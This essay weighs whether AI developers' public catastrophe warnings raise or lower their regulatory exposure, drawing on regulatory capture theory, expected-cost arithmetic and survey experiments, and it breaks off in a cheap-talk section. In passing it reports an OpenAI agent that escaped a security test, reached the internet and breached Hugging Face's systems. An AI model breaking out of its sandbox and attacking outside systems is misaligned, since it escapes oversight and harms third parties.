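# Do public catastrophe warnings raise or lower an AI developer's regulatory exposure?

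## What counts as a warning and what counts as exposure

A public catastrophe warning is a statement by an AI developer, or one of its leaders, that AI could cause mass casualties, loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. Since 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all issued such warnings about the technology their companies sell. All three companies are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose models, and they are the obvious targets of any law that legislators might write in response. Some observers expect the warnings to bring heavy regulation on the companies. Others think the warnings let the companies help write rules that suit large incumbents, or steer legislators away from more burdensome rules.

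At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, recorded in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He suggested that the government consider licensing and testing models above a capability threshold. Christina Montgomery, a vice president of IBM, also asked for regulation. Senator Dick Durbin described their message as "stop me before I innovate again" and said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

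Durbin's surprise rests on the assumption that a company asking for regulation is asking for higher costs. Whether that is true depends on which rule the government adopts, what it would have adopted without the request, and how much the rule costs competitors.

### Three kinds of warning

Some warnings are only general statements of risk. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a model example. Its signatories, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, said in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They named no law, agency or company, and the sentence contains no fact that a regulator or a plaintiff could use. A general statement can help put AI on a legislature's agenda, but it doesn't specify what the legislature should do.

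A disclosure is more specific, and riskier for the company that makes it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a later announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company conceded that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough to release such capabilities generally and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

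Companies also disclose incidents. On 21 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI said that its own pre-release models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models and datasets. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, described an agent that escaped the confines of a security test, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had less choice about speaking than Anthropic had, because Hugging Face had publicly reported the breach the week before. Voluntary or not, a disclosure includes dates, systems and sometimes victims, which an agency or a court can act on.

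Other statements call for a particular policy, such as the licences Altman suggested. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold (a set amount of training computation), and the government could block the release of any model that failed. A policy call bears directly on the cost of regulation, because the speaker proposes what the rule should contain. At the 2023 hearing, Montgomery wanted rules for specific uses of AI and none for the technology itself, while Altman wanted licences for powerful models. Both companies were, in Durbin's phrase, pleading for regulation, but their proposed rules would have applied to largely different firms.

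A single text can list general dangers, describe an incident and set out a plan, as Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) does. The incident it describes, the Hugging Face breach, was a competitor's, but Amodei added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and that every frontier company should behave as if the breach had been its own. Amodei also forecasts mass unemployment, but such forecasts fall outside the definition of a catastrophe warning.

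### The warnings from 2023 to 2026

The one-sentence statement on extinction appeared on 30 May 2023, two weeks after Altman's testimony. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories and noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compiled a record of what each company's leaders had said since. In July 2023 Amodei warned Congress that AI could enable the creation of biological weapons within two to three years. That September Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, told senators there was some chance that AI would kill everyone. In 2025 Amodei was still warning of threats to millions of lives, and he called that year's Paris summit on AI a "missed opportunity". Other leaders said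 little or said the opposite. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed existential risk as "complete B.S." in 2024. Google's leaders were divided. Hassabis warned regularly in interviews, while the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the biggest risk could be missing out.

In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, two years after he had proposed something close to it. Yet that same year OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its models could help skilled people create biological weapons. The company kept disclosing risks after Altman dropped his policy proposal, which is a good reason to treat policy proposals and risk disclosures as separate kinds of warning.

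Warnings came faster in 2026. In his January essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Mythos announcement followed in April, the essay proposing an aviation-style regulator in June, and OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July.

A week after that disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They argued that competition deters any company or country from slowing down alone. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. Most signatories spoke only for themselves, but Amodei and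 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed. Meta's leaders had not taken part in 2023.

In an essay published on the weekend of 12 September, Amodei argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with access like an employee's. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reported that Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the call. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was less enthusiastic; he backed independent evaluators but wanted AI's benefits spread faster. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits on AI systems that build better AI systems. He again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

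### Exposure as probability times cost

Regulatory exposure is the cost that a developer can expect from laws, agency action and litigation, with each possible cost weighted by its probability. In symbols:

E = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + …

Each numbered term stands for one possible rule or legal action, where p is the chance that it happens and c is its cost to the developer if it does.

In the simplest case, only one law is possible. Suppose that without a warning, it has a 0.3 chance of passing and would cost the company 10 units, so the company's exposure is 0.3 × 10 = 3. Suppose also that if the company warns of catastrophe and helps draft the law, the chance rises to 0.5 but the cost falls to 5. The company is then better off even though regulation is more likely, because its exposure has fallen to 2.5.

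The result is easy to reverse:

| Case | Chance of the law | Cost if it passes | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| Warning halves the cost | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Warning trims the cost a little | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Warning halves the cost but makes the law far likelier | 0.7 | 5 | 3.5 |

At a probability of 0.5, the break-even cost is 6, because 0.5 times 6 is again 3. More generally, exposure falls only if the ratio of new cost to old cost is less than the ratio of old probability to new probability, which here is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

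"Warnings bring regulation" and "warnings lower exposure" can both be true, because the first is a claim about p and the second is about p times c. Evidence that bills multiplied after the warnings covers only p, and evidence that a company got a bill softened covers only c, so neither alone shows whether exposure rose or fell.

When legislators are considering more than one law, a warning can also make one more likely to pass and another less likely. Suppose a reporting law would cost a developer 5 and has a 0.2 chance of passing, while a strict liability law would cost 20 and has a 0.1 chance. Exposure is 1 plus 2, or 3. If talk of catastrophe raises the reporting law's chance to 0.5 and doesn't affect the liability law, exposure rises to 4.5. If legislators also lose interest in liability and its chance drops to 0.02, exposure is 2.9. So if catastrophe talk diverts attention from costlier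 rules, as the deflection claim holds, it lowers the developer's exposure in this example only when the liability law's chance falls below 0.025, a quarter of what it was.

Preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, also affects a developer's total exposure, since one federal statute can remove the exposure created by several states' laws. A developer trying to lower its exposure would presumably want such a statute. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quoted Amodei asking for roughly the opposite, a federal law that was mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and left states free to go further in most areas.

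Nobody can observe these probabilities, and the numbers above are invented to illustrate the formula. The formula also leaves out any benefits of a warning. Amodei wrote in November that many recruits had chosen Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, and a company could rationally accept more exposure in exchange for better staff. The formula doesn't include motive either, because a sincere warning can lower exposure and a cynical one can raise it.

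### Whose exposure

A law prompted by one company's warning applies to the others too. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, but a licensing regime would still have covered Meta. It therefore matters whether "exposure" means the whole industry's exposure, the speaker's own, or the speaker's exposure relative to its rivals.

A warning can raise a developer's own exposure and the industry's total while lowering the developer's exposure relative to a rival's. Suppose two developers each face a 0.3 chance of a law that would cost them 10 apiece, so each has an exposure of 3. One issues a warning, and the chance rises to 0.5 for a law that would cost the speaker 7 and its rival 12. The speaker's exposure rises to 3.5 and the rival's to 6, which brings the industry's total from 6 to 9.5. The speaker's exposure is now 2.5 lower than the rival's, though the two started equal. When a firm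 accepts a burden because it falls more heavily on competitors, economists call this raising rivals' costs.

Costs can differ like this simply because a company that already does what a law requires pays little extra when the law takes effect. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and, in the same passage, called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, took a sceptical view of this pattern, writing that Amodei keeps asking the federal government to impose his own proposed rules on every frontier company and that the idea has met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

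Karpf has a point about competitive position, since a limit on every company's speed tends to favor the leader. But Anthropic has also accepted disadvantages that no rival had to share. Lotz reported that it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Until a law makes the others wait too, such a delay worsens the company's relative position. Outsiders cannot easily check how much the delay hurt the company.

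### Why timing proves little

The effect of a warning on exposure is the difference between what a company faces after speaking and what it would have faced had it kept quiet. Only the first can be observed. Comparing exposure before and after the warnings is almost useless for estimating this difference in the years 2023 to 2026, because capabilities, incidents, warnings and bills all increased together.

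Amodei's essays show why it is hard to separate the effect of a warning from the effect of the events around it. In June he cited Mythos as the leading evidence that transparency rules were no longer enough, and observed that many policymakers were already growing more open to acting. In September he said he had changed his mind because progress had sped up sharply since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. White noted that just before that essay, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had left over fears that AI could soon be out of control. A legislator who drafted a bill that October might have been responding to the essay, the breach or the models themselves, and the timing is consistent with all three.

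Politics can also influence warnings. Fortune (2025) compared Altman's two Senate appearances. In 2023, lawmakers were preoccupied with safety and Altman proposed a licensing agency. By 2025, both lawmakers and Altman had shifted their focus to innovation. If executives call for rules mainly when rules already look likely, warnings and bills will rise and fall together even if no warning changes a vote.

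Elections are another confounder. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, wrote that American legislation had largely stalled, but that this could change once Democrats took control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, after midterms in which voters had shown their unhappiness with AI. Any law Congress passes in 2027 will have followed both Amodei's November essay and the midterms.

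Better evidence has to come from narrower comparisons, such as how a bill's text changed after a company wrote to its sponsor, how the same administration treated companies that warned and those that did not, or how share prices moved in the days around a statement. These comparisons all have weaknesses. For example, companies that warn differ from the rest in other ways. But none of the comparisons relies only on the fact that a warning came before a law.

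Disclosures are the hardest case. When Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, officials learned of the danger and received the warning at the same time, so an official who then wanted tighter rules may have been reacting more to the model than to the announcement. The proper comparison is with what would have happened if Anthropic had built Mythos and kept quiet. That silence might not have lasted, though. Hugging Face, for example, reported its breach a week before OpenAI said whose models were responsible.

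## The case that warnings lower exposure

Observers who think catastrophe warnings help AI companies suggest two mechanisms. Companies that warn may help write rules that burden their competitors more, or talk of future disasters may divert legislators from costlier rules on present harms. Either mechanism could exist without the other, and testing each requires different evidence.

### How a firm can gain from a rule that burdens it

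The usual starting point is "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), in which the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit. A handful of firms may each gain a great deal from a favourable rule, so they organise and lobby for it. The cost is spread across many customers, each of whom loses too little to fight back. The standard example is a licence that keeps new competitors out.

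In "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a firm can profit from a rule that costs it money too. Competitors with higher costs charge higher prices, so the firm can raise its own price without losing customers. If its sales stay the same,

change in profit = units sold × (rise in price − rise in the firm's own cost per unit)

and the firm gains whenever its price rises by more than its own unit cost.

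Fixed costs make this condition easier to meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that audits cost every developer $20 million a year. A large developer with 100 million subscribers pays 20 cents per subscriber, and a small one with a million pays $20. If the small developer's higher prices allow the large one to charge each subscriber $1 more a year, the large developer collects an extra $100 million, or $80 million after paying for its audits. But if the law exempts small developers, they have no new cost to pass on, and the large developer loses $20 million. The same happens if customers can switch to a foreign model that the law doesn't cover.

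Even in the profitable case, the large developer's own regulatory exposure has risen by $20 million. Showing that a warning lowers exposure therefore also requires showing that the government would otherwise have adopted something more expensive.

Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983) explains why such rules attract support from people with nothing to gain. In Yandle's example, Baptists supported a ban on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal competitors one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban. The two groups never had to meet, and the Baptists' sincerity made the arrangement work better.

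The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies all three ideas to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It attributes two motives to the developers. They expect harsher rules if they stay out of the process, and they face fierce competition, as the lead at the frontier passes among five or six companies and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. Only the first motive concerns total exposure. R Street argues from incentives and gives no example of an AI rule that has shut out a rival.

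### Who makes the charge, and how their versions differ

The best-known accuser is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI. In October 2025 Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

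Sacks returned to the theme after Amodei's September 2026 essay. He said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic", in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported the stronger suggestion that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated".

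Sacks made the most specific version of his argument in response to Amodei's November plan for audits and embedded evaluators. He wrote that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models, and that they would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses are building. VandeHei and Allen (2026), who quoted the post in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, added that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, particularly ones that people can download and customise. Sacks's argument is nearly identical to Salop and Scheffman's, and it depends on the rule covering those small models.

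Advocates of open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, made the charge well before Sacks. In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used Yandle's terms, calling the heads of AI companies bootleggers who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. That October Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture. Besides fixed costs, these advocates also worry about rules that require a developer to keep control of its model. A developer that has published its weights can't monitor or recall them, so it may be unable to comply however much it spends.

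Critics on the left complain that the companies want too little regulation. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) called Trump "a fool to say no regulation's needed" in its standfirst, which also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, pointed out that OpenAI qualifies its calls for regulation, asking for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold, "thus excluding everything that they already have out in commercial use".

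Karpf described Amodei's September plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Karpf's most detailed objection was to the embedded evaluators. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but they have the force of government behind them. Karpf thought that evaluators working in a company's offices without that backing, for a fraction of its engineers' pay, would soon apply for jobs there. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) makes a related argument about privacy tools, evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques as means of legal influence, though it covers the techniques companies adopt and not what their leaders say about catastrophe.

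The accusers use the same phrase but disagree about what rules the warnings will produce. Sacks expects heavy rules that small companies can't afford, while West and Karpf expect light rules, or rules written around what the companies issuing the warnings already do. The two predictions can't both be right about how burdensome a given law will be.

Sacks and some of these critics favour a similar remedy. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wants product liability, rather than a government approval system, to discipline AI. Karpf cited Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission could already do more to hold the industry liable for harm. Liability makes a company pay after its product has hurt someone, with no obvious limit on the amount. If warnings push legislators from liability towards audits, a developer's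 expected costs could well fall.

Anthropic rejected the charge. Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a long rebuttal. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", though Fortune (2025) noted that his firm has invested in the company. The accusers also have interests. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, and LeCun's employer was giving away models that a licensing regime might have restricted.

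### What researchers on capture have found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. That definition covers both the complaint that a company watered down a law and the complaint that it obtained a licensing scheme to keep out competitors.

In January and February 2024, Wei interviewed experts on AI policy in 17 sessions of 40 to 60 minutes. They included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States, the European Union and Britain. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

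Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy such as lobbying and private meetings came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in 9. A catastrophe warning is clearly a form of agenda-setting, but most of the experts' examples were arguments against regulation, such as the claims that America must win an arms race with China, that safety rules hold back innovation, and that open-source software drives growth. A smaller number fit the regulatory capture argument better. For example, one think-tank executive thought that voluntary company policies, such as Anthropic's rules for scaling up its models, effectively set the agenda for regulators.

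Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One said AI companies had no reason to build regulatory barriers yet because they hadn't learned to sell their products. The other, an economist, said the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", since a company that can afford the training can also afford compliance. A former congressional staffer described how a large company could get its own practices written into law, forcing competitors to meet the same standard at no extra cost to itself.

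These opinions date from early 2024, and some are out of date. According to Karpf, Anthropic had reported two consecutive profitable quarters by September 2026, so the point about unsold products no longer holds. The economist's point still applies to frontier rivals, but not to the makers of small custom models that Sacks has in mind, who never pay for a billion-dollar training run. Most of the interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had.

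Later research adds little direct support for a link with warnings. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) coded 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, for signs of capture. They found arguments that served to justify capture in 49 articles and sorted them into 11 groups, none of which is about catastrophe. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, complaints about red tape appeared in 15, and arguments about national interest and competitiveness were also common. The Reuters articles came from periods between October 2023 and March 2025, before the warnings of 2026, and the researchers did not try to measure effects. Still, if catastrophe talk had been the industry's main tool against regulation in those years, one would expect it to appear on the list.

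Metcalf makes the more theoretical case in "AI Safety and Regulatory Capture" (*AI & Society*, 2025). According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Metcalf argues that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture because powerful incumbents can exploit safety rules for economic or political advantage, and details the harms and injustices that could follow. This is a reason to inspect such rules closely, but it doesn't show whether capture has taken place, since a vulnerability can go unexploited for years.

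### Deflection and the comparison with tobacco

Deflection would spare a developer rules on the products it already sells, such as rules on discrimination, deepfakes and misinformation.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI executives' warnings with the tobacco industry's response to evidence of harm. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, worried that new scientific findings would lead the government to curb smoking. They decided to ask for more evidence instead of disputing the findings directly, and "more research is needed" became the standard reply of industries under threat. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives pursue the same goal differently, by leaving the evidence of current harm unchallenged and pointing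 to a much larger future harm that they say only they can control.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is a sequence of events in Europe. A 2021 European Commission document did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In March 2023, while the EU's AI Act was under negotiation, Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them then observed. That September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Some months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

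The sequence is suggestive, but the AI Act still became law in 2024. It kept its rules for uses such as hiring, where discrimination is the main concern, and gained extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models. In this case, concern about large-scale risk seems to have added rules. The complaints about innovation and red tape that Birhane and colleagues recorded could explain the later push to weaken the Act, even if extinction warnings played no part.

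The tobacco comparison is also weak in another way. Doubt about whether cigarettes cause cancer is a reason to delay regulation, but a developer that says its product might kill millions has conceded the danger, and a legislator or plaintiff can quote that concession against it. Kayser-Bril notes that in March 2026 litigation over addictive design, where damages were at stake, experts for Meta and YouTube returned to the old argument that the evidence was too thin.

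### What the survey experiments found

If talk of catastrophe deflects attention from AI's immediate harms, the effect should be detectable in individuals. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. The researchers recruited participants through the survey platform Prolific, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and preregistered their hypotheses.

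One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

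The existential headlines did what one would expect to fears of catastrophe, raising AI's perceived capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The deflection claim concerns the effect of the same headlines on ratings of *immediate* harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
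| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing, and the researchers adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses. Deflection would make the effects negative, but six of the seven are positive, including the only one that clearly stands out from chance. The exception is the second study's 0.42-point drop in perceived impact, and its P value is just above the usual 0.05 cut-off. That drop would matter a good deal if it were real, but the third study was larger, used the same ten-point scale and found a small increase.

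These experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of deflection, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. But they tested the effect of a few minutes of reading, not three years of extinction headlines. They also varied the subject of the news without isolating the effect of hearing it from a company's own chief executive.

### Why public attention is not legislative attention

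Survey respondents can rate every risk as serious, but legislators have to choose which ones to act on. A committee has a limited number of hearing days, a sponsor can push only a few bills, and party leaders decide which of them reach a vote. One subject can therefore crowd out another even if every member worries equally about both. Catastrophe warnings might also have the opposite effect, by getting AI onto the legislative calendar and so helping a bill about deepfakes get time too.

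*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, interprets Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. That would be deflection at the institutional level, which is the level that matters for a developer's regulatory exposure, and experiments like Hoes and Gilardi's could not detect it.

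Some legislators have noticed the danger of distraction. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Britain's House of Lords later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyber attacks and child abuse material, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Such lawmakers are at least less likely to be distracted without noticing.

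In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". VandeHei and Allen reported that the eleven weeks after Amodei's essay that month brought no new laws and no real enforcement, only a voluntary accord that the companies signed at the White House. The administration was resisting regulation of AI in general, and it is hard to name a rule on present harms that it would have adopted had Amodei said nothing. The accord is therefore weak evidence that the warnings deflected regulation, although a voluntary promise burdens companies less than a statute.

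### Motive, sincerity and signatories with nothing to sell

Much of the case for both mechanisms is that the companies would benefit, which establishes a motive but not an effect. A firm can want protection from competitors and fail to get it. Motives are also too easy to find. Critics interpret a developer's support for a rule as an attempt to keep out competitors and its opposition as an attempt to save money. If both count as evidence of capture, nothing a company does could be evidence against capture.

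Defenders of the companies tend to answer that their leaders mean what they say, and they may well be right. Karpf, who wants Amodei to have far less influence over policy, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, and R Street says the same of many safety advocates. But sincerity settles very little, because a chief executive can honestly believe that audits prevent disasters and also run the company best placed to pass them. Yandle's theory applies whether or not the bootlegger believes the Baptist's moral argument. A warning that profits the speaker may also be true, and if it is, the resulting rule may serve the public even while it burdens competitors. A rule that serves the public would not be capture under Wei and colleagues' definition.

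A better reply is that many signatories of the warnings had no company to protect. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the May 2023 statement, which Kayser-Bril wrongly attributes to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Hoes and Gilardi describe its signatories as leading AI scientists as well as chief executives. A university researcher gains nothing when a start-up's compliance costs go up. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter are a weaker example, because many people at AI companies own shares in them.

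The independent signatories are strong evidence that companies did not invent the fear of extinction as a business tactic, but much weaker evidence about how warnings affect regulatory exposure. In Yandle's account, a self-interested firm needs disinterested support, so a capture theorist can accept that every professor on the list was sincere without changing the rest of the argument.

### What the view predicts

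What would distinguish a helpful warning from a costly one is the content of the rules and who pays for them. The two mechanisms make different predictions:

| Evidence | If warnings help companies shape the rules | If warnings deflect from costlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | After companies weigh in, texts move towards what those companies already do, and liability or approval provisions shrink | Bills on bias, deepfakes and similar harms stall where catastrophe gets the most attention |
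| Company letters | Companies that warn support duties they already meet and oppose the ones that would change their behaviour | Companies that warn back rules for future models and resist rules for products on sale |
| Cost burdens | Compliance takes a larger share of revenue at smaller or later-arriving competitors | Total costs stay low for the whole industry, including companies that never warned |
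| Stock prices | Incumbents' shares hold up or rise on news of such rules, and smaller rivals' shares fall | Shares across the industry hold up or rise after prominent warnings |

Some findings would count heavily against the view. A law that places large new costs on frontier developers and exempts all smaller ones would contradict both Sacks and his critics on the left, because it would neither burden start-ups nor be light. So would a letter in which a company that issues warnings asks for a duty that its competitors already meet and it does not. The informative bills are those whose first draft from the sponsor survives, since a reader can compare that draft with the text after the companies had sent their letters.

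Stock prices need the most careful interpretation. The relevant measure is the abnormal return, the part of a share's price movement that the general market does not explain. But a warning also tells investors about things other than regulation. When a developer announces that its model can break into almost any computer system, investors also learn that the model is very capable. A rise in the share price that day would fit the capture theory, but it would fit equally well with investors ignoring the regulatory news and responding to a better product. Days when a bill advances or fails and no new model is in the news provide a cleaner test.

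## The case that warnings raise exposure

Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture and of causing a frenzy of state regulation. The second charge also supports the view that warnings raise a developer's exposure. If Anthropic's warnings did bring about a wave of state laws, Anthropic has to obey those laws along with everyone else. Safety advocates hope that warnings produce rules and opponents of regulation fear that they do, so both groups share this view despite agreeing on little else.

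### From a warning to a rule

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that an issue gets legislators' attention when officials see a problem, someone has a policy ready and the political mood favours action, all at the same time. A general warning only helps officials see a problem. A call for a specific policy, such as Amodei's proposal for an aviation-style regulator, also gives legislators something to vote on. Neither can change who controls Congress, so a warning might have no effect for years and then matter after an election.

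Warnings seem to have drawn little public attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the one-sentence statement of 2023 and other prominent appeals. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers were covering suicides linked to chatbots. But the paper also notes that elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome when the public ignores an issue. A chief executive who testifies to a committee might influence its agenda even if few people watch the hearing.

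A warning also gives politicians an admission to quote. It is much harder to mock a senator for saying that AI could kill millions when the senator is quoting the head of an AI company. By September 2026 Vice President JD Vance was describing the companies as "begging the government to regulate them" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). Durbin, a Democrat, had said nearly the same thing in 2023. The administration kept resisting regulation, however, so the admission didn't force anyone to act.

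Campaigners for a ban also use the companies' words. The Future of Life Institute, which compiled the record of what company leaders have said about extreme risk, published a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence. The call's preamble cites the companies' stated goal of building such systems within a decade. That month the institute also released *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults in which three-quarters wanted strong regulation. Some commentators feared such escalation from the start. In May 2023 a columnist for Fortune (2023) sensed "a whiff of moral panic" and warned that bad laws could easily follow.

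Warnings can also undermine the industry's most common argument for delay, that rules are premature. Amodei used to accept a version of it. By his account, the form of the risks was so unclear in 2023 and 2024 that early legislation might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers, so Anthropic supported only transparency rules. By June 2026 he thought "the risks are clearly here". Other companies can still argue that a particular bill is badly written, but now that a leading developer has changed its position, they will find it harder to argue that the bill comes too early.

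A company that warns also sets a standard for its own conduct. Amodei wrote in November that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". If Anthropic's internal documents ever reveal serious doubts about safety, a legislator or a plaintiff could quote that sentence to argue that the company broke its promise.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

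This argument depends on whether people believe the warning. In "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't, and whose statements bind no one and have no direct consequences for the speaker. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel showed that cheap talk can carry some information if the two sides' interests are close enough.

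Suppose AI's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A company knows the number and a legislator does not. The legislator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, while the company wants them 0.1 laxer. The company can warn or stay quiet.

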